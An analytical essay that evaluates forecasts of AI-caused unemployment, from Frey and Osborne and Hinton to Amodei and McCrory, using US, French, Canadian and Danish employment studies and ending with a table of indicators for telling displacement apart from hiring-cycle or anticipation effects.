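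If the high-risk classification were read as a forecast of employment, it would already look poor. The number of insurance underwriters, who were among the workers at greatest risk, had grown by 16.4%, according to *Artificial intelligence is not going to take all our jobs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill. Between 2013 and 2024, the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.6 million to 2.1 million, and the number of paralegals from about 270,000 to more than 350,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same period, the number of cashiers fell from 3.3 million to about 3.1 million, and the number of telemarketers fell by more than half. All these occupations were in the high-risk group, so the label did not reliably predict which occupations would shrink within a decade.

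Frey and Osborne also seem to have got the order of automation wrong. They expected transport, office and factory work to be automated first, and work that needs creativity or social skill last. They listed mathematicians as low-risk because the job involves developing new principles. AI has since solved open research problems in mathematics, but nearly all trucks still have drivers.

Later events have also undercut Osborne and Frey's best example of the algorithm's accuracy. The specialists had thought that machines could not replace waiters, but the algorithm predicted that they could. In 2018 Osborne and Frey wrote that a waiterless restaurant chain called Eatsa had proved the algorithm right. Eatsa closed its restaurants the following year, and the United States still has more than two million waiters, even though ordering from a screen is feasible.

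### Hinton's radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He predicted that deep learning would overtake them within five years, then added that it might take ten. Both periods are now over. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, which find possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help to draft reports. Yet the United States, which had more than 35,000 radiologists in 2023, is short of them, and patients at some hospitals wait more than a month for results.

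Hinton was partly right about the technology, since AI now does some of the work very well. But his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, and following it would have made the current shortage worse. An American who started medical school in 2016 would be finishing specialist training about now.

He had treated reading scans as the whole job, but radiologists also check the scan against the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, explain the result and sign the report. Meanwhile, an ageing population needed more scans.

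### Amodei's warning and McCrory's reply

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast runs until May 2030, so it has not expired. Amodei gave no probability, so if unemployment is still 4% then, he could reply that he never said how likely the rise was.

Amodei has shifted his emphasis several times since May 2025. As Lichtenberg recounts, he described AI in January 2026 as a "general labor substitute for humans". That May he suggested that people would expand into whatever part of their job AI left over, and in June he argued that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. A scorer should use his May 2025 statement because it has numbers and a deadline.

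Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published his assessment in July 2026, drawing on 18 months of the company's research. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was roughly one vacancy for every unemployed person, and the share of people of prime working age with a job was close to its highest in decades. He also found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Anthropic's model Claude to automate, relative to workers whose jobs contain few. He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. He found no occupation in the US government's catalogue in which Claude handles every task.

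McCrory's evidence counts against the fastest version of Amodei's forecast. If AI were already replacing office workers wholesale, their unemployment should have started to rise faster than other workers'. But this evidence does not refute a warning that runs to 2030. McCrory's own forecast covered only one year, and in it he wrote that he did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment by mid-2027.

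Unemployment can also rise quickly. An increase from 4.2% to 10% over four years would put about 10 million more people out of work. The American rate rose faster than that after the end of 2007, doubling from 5% to 10% in less than two years.

The comparison between occupations also leaves out people looking for their first job. American statisticians classify unemployed people by the last job they held, so a graduate who has never worked and can't find a programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. McCrory's method would therefore miss much of the damage if AI mainly stopped firms from hiring beginners, and other researchers have found signs of trouble there.

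### The gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how many of a job's tasks a language model could help with or do.

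Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no general collapse. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the two most exposed groups now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have if they had kept pace with the others.

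By the same measure, the gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025. Older workers have no comparable gap. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people tend to have AI do a task for them rather than help them with it. It grew mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. This is almost the reverse of what happened to American telephone operators, when those already in the job suffered most and newcomers found other work.

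In their summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) present the 19% as a description of what happened, not as an estimate of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys.

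Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people had dropped most in exposed occupations (*Generative AI*, a Banque de France post, October 2026). According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, such hires among people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed jobs between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed jobs. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs shrinks with workers' age.

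However, fewer young people also left the exposed jobs. The number whose permanent contracts ended fell by 23%, compared with 6% in the least exposed jobs. Suppose an exposed occupation used to take on 100 young people a month and lose 100. It would now take on 72 and lose 77, so its young workforce would shrink by only 5 a month despite the 28% drop in hiring. Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

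Canadian evidence is more reassuring about AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a Statistics Canada study, which found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something else must therefore be responsible for at least part of the decline.

### What Danish employers did

All these comparisons are between occupations that AI could affect and occupations that it mostly couldn't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, instead compared workers who used AI with similar workers who didn't, before and after chatbots arrived. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their AI use, covering 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They then matched the answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs up to December 2024.

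Users' pay and hours had not changed measurably, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment had declined in exposed occupations, as in America, but it had declined just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots as at those that did.

This is the best evidence that AI had not replaced young workers by the end of 2024, but it has two weaknesses. About 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer didn't promote them, so the comparison is between workplaces with more and less AI use, which makes any effect harder to detect. The records also stop before AI agents came into wide use.

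### Displacement, the hiring cycle or anticipation

The simplest explanation for the gap among young workers is that AI has begun to displace them. The gap may appear only among the young because beginners mostly contribute what they learnt from books and courses, which language models are also good at, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment has fallen in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, and that experienced workers' employment has grown in those that depend on practical experience.

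A second possible cause is interest rates, which central banks raised sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared. When firms stop expanding, young applicants suffer first, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. The drop in departures in France fits this account, since people tend to stay in their jobs when vacancies are scarce, and fewer departures mean fewer vacancies. The Economist notes that American graduates were struggling before ChatGPT's launch.

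But a general hiring slump doesn't easily explain why exposed jobs did so much worse than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They also allowed for remote work. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports that remote work is another suspected cause because it weakens firms' incentive to hire young people.

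Finally, firms may be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do. Training a junior accountant takes time and money, so a firm that thinks AI will do the junior's work in two years has little reason to hire one. In that case, hiring would fall even at firms that hardly use AI, which is what Humlum and Vestergaard found. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

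The job cuts executives expect from AI are small, but they could still affect young people greatly. *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm, and on average the executives expected it to reduce their headcount by 0.7%. If about 8% of employees are aged 22 to 25, and firms made the whole cut by hiring fewer people that age, the age group would lose nearly 9% of its jobs.

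The reasons companies give for job cuts are not very reliable, though. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, warns that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

The truth is probably a mixture of the three explanations. The hiring cycle explains the general weakness in youth hiring well, including in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI. It explains the American gap less well, because that gap was still widening in mid-2026. AI probably contributes to the American gap, either because firms are using it or because of what they expect from it.

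### Why steady totals are weak evidence

According to SmarterArticles, The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about a million American jobs since mid-2023, against about 200,000 layoffs that employers blamed on it. The layoff count excludes people whom firms decided not to hire, and many of the new jobs are in building data centres, so they may last only as long as the construction boom. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a jobs collapse that has already begun.

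They are much less informative about 2030, because the technology is changing so fast. Lee (2026) argues in *Position* that the relationship between exposure and employment will probably change as systems improve. Statistics also appear late, and firms take time to reorganise. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete has kept doubling every seven months, AI can now complete tasks about eleven times as long as it could when Humlum and Vestergaard's records ended.

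Another problem is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main exposure ratings come from GPT-4, which was released in 2023. If newer systems are affecting jobs that GPT-4 could not help with, those jobs are in the comparison group, and the measured gap will be too small.

Normal unemployment in mid-2026 should only slightly lower a forecaster's estimate of the chance that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2030. Suppose, hypothetically, that the estimate starts at 10%. The forecaster thinks normal unemployment in mid-2026 is 95% likely if mass unemployment is not coming and 80% likely if it is, because most of the losses would come later. Seeing normal unemployment then should lower the estimate to about 8.6%. Normal unemployment in mid-2029 would be much stronger evidence. If it were only 20% likely with mass unemployment coming by 2030, and still 95% likely otherwise, the estimate would drop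 from 10% to about 2%.

Extrapolating the bad news is also risky because conditions are changing fast. The gap for young workers grew by about four percentage points in a year, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they do not know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

### What to watch for

The explanations imply different outcomes, so better data should help distinguish between them. The table lists rough thresholds based on these differences. The 2.5% threshold for growth comes from The Economist, and the 2% is the smallest effect that the Danish data could rule out. The other figures are judgement calls, and a forecaster who prefers different ones should choose them before the data arrive.

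| What to watch | If AI is displacing workers | If the hiring cycle is to blame | If firms are anticipating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | Passes 25% and spreads to people over 30 | Falls below 10% within two years of a recovery in hiring | Shrinks only if firms come to expect less of AI |
| Young people's employment at firms that use AI heavily | More than 2% lower than at similar firms | About the same as at similar firms | About the same as at similar firms |
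| Growth and pay over three years | GDP per person grows by more than 2.5% a year and real wages by less than half as much | Growth and wages recover together | Neither changes much |
| Job losses by industry | More than half of industries cut jobs for a year while output grows | Losses are mostly in industries that depend on borrowing | Hiring slows, with few layoffs |
| Exposed jobs lost in the next recession | Less than half return within two years of output recovering | They return as fast as other jobs | They return late, once firms need the staff |

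The young workers' gap is the easiest of these to follow because the Stanford researchers update it every month. At its recent pace, it would reach 25% around the end of 2027. Only a comparison of actual users with non-users can separate displacement from anticipation, so someone would need to repeat the Danish study with data from 2026 or later.

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, growth should be fast while wages are weak. Fast growth with rising wages would resemble the 1950s and 1960s, when American workers did well. Weak wages without fast growth would look like an ordinary slump, since replacing many people with machines should raise output per worker. One year of fast growth is not enough evidence, because growth is often fast just after a recession.

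Most of the six-percentage-point fall in the US labour share came before generative AI existed, so a further slow decline would be poor evidence about AI's effects. A fall of one percentage point a year for three years would be several times faster than the earlier trend and much harder to explain without AI.

Job losses across many industries would help to rule out causes other than AI, such as higher interest rates, which hurt housebuilding most. If law firms, insurers, retailers and publishers all cut staff while selling more, a technology they all use would be a likely cause.

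The Economist expects any disruption to show up in a recession, when struggling companies have to make radical changes. The best evidence of AI's effect would be employment recovering more slowly in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs where it fell just as far. A slow recovery in total employment would not show that AI was the cause, because American employment took until 2014 to regain its level from before the 2008 crisis.

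The same comparison will matter for Amodei's warning, since a financial crash alone could push unemployment to 10% before May 2030. To conclude that AI caused the rise in the way he described, a scorer would need to find that the losses were concentrated in entry-level office work and that firms maintained their output without the workers they laid off.
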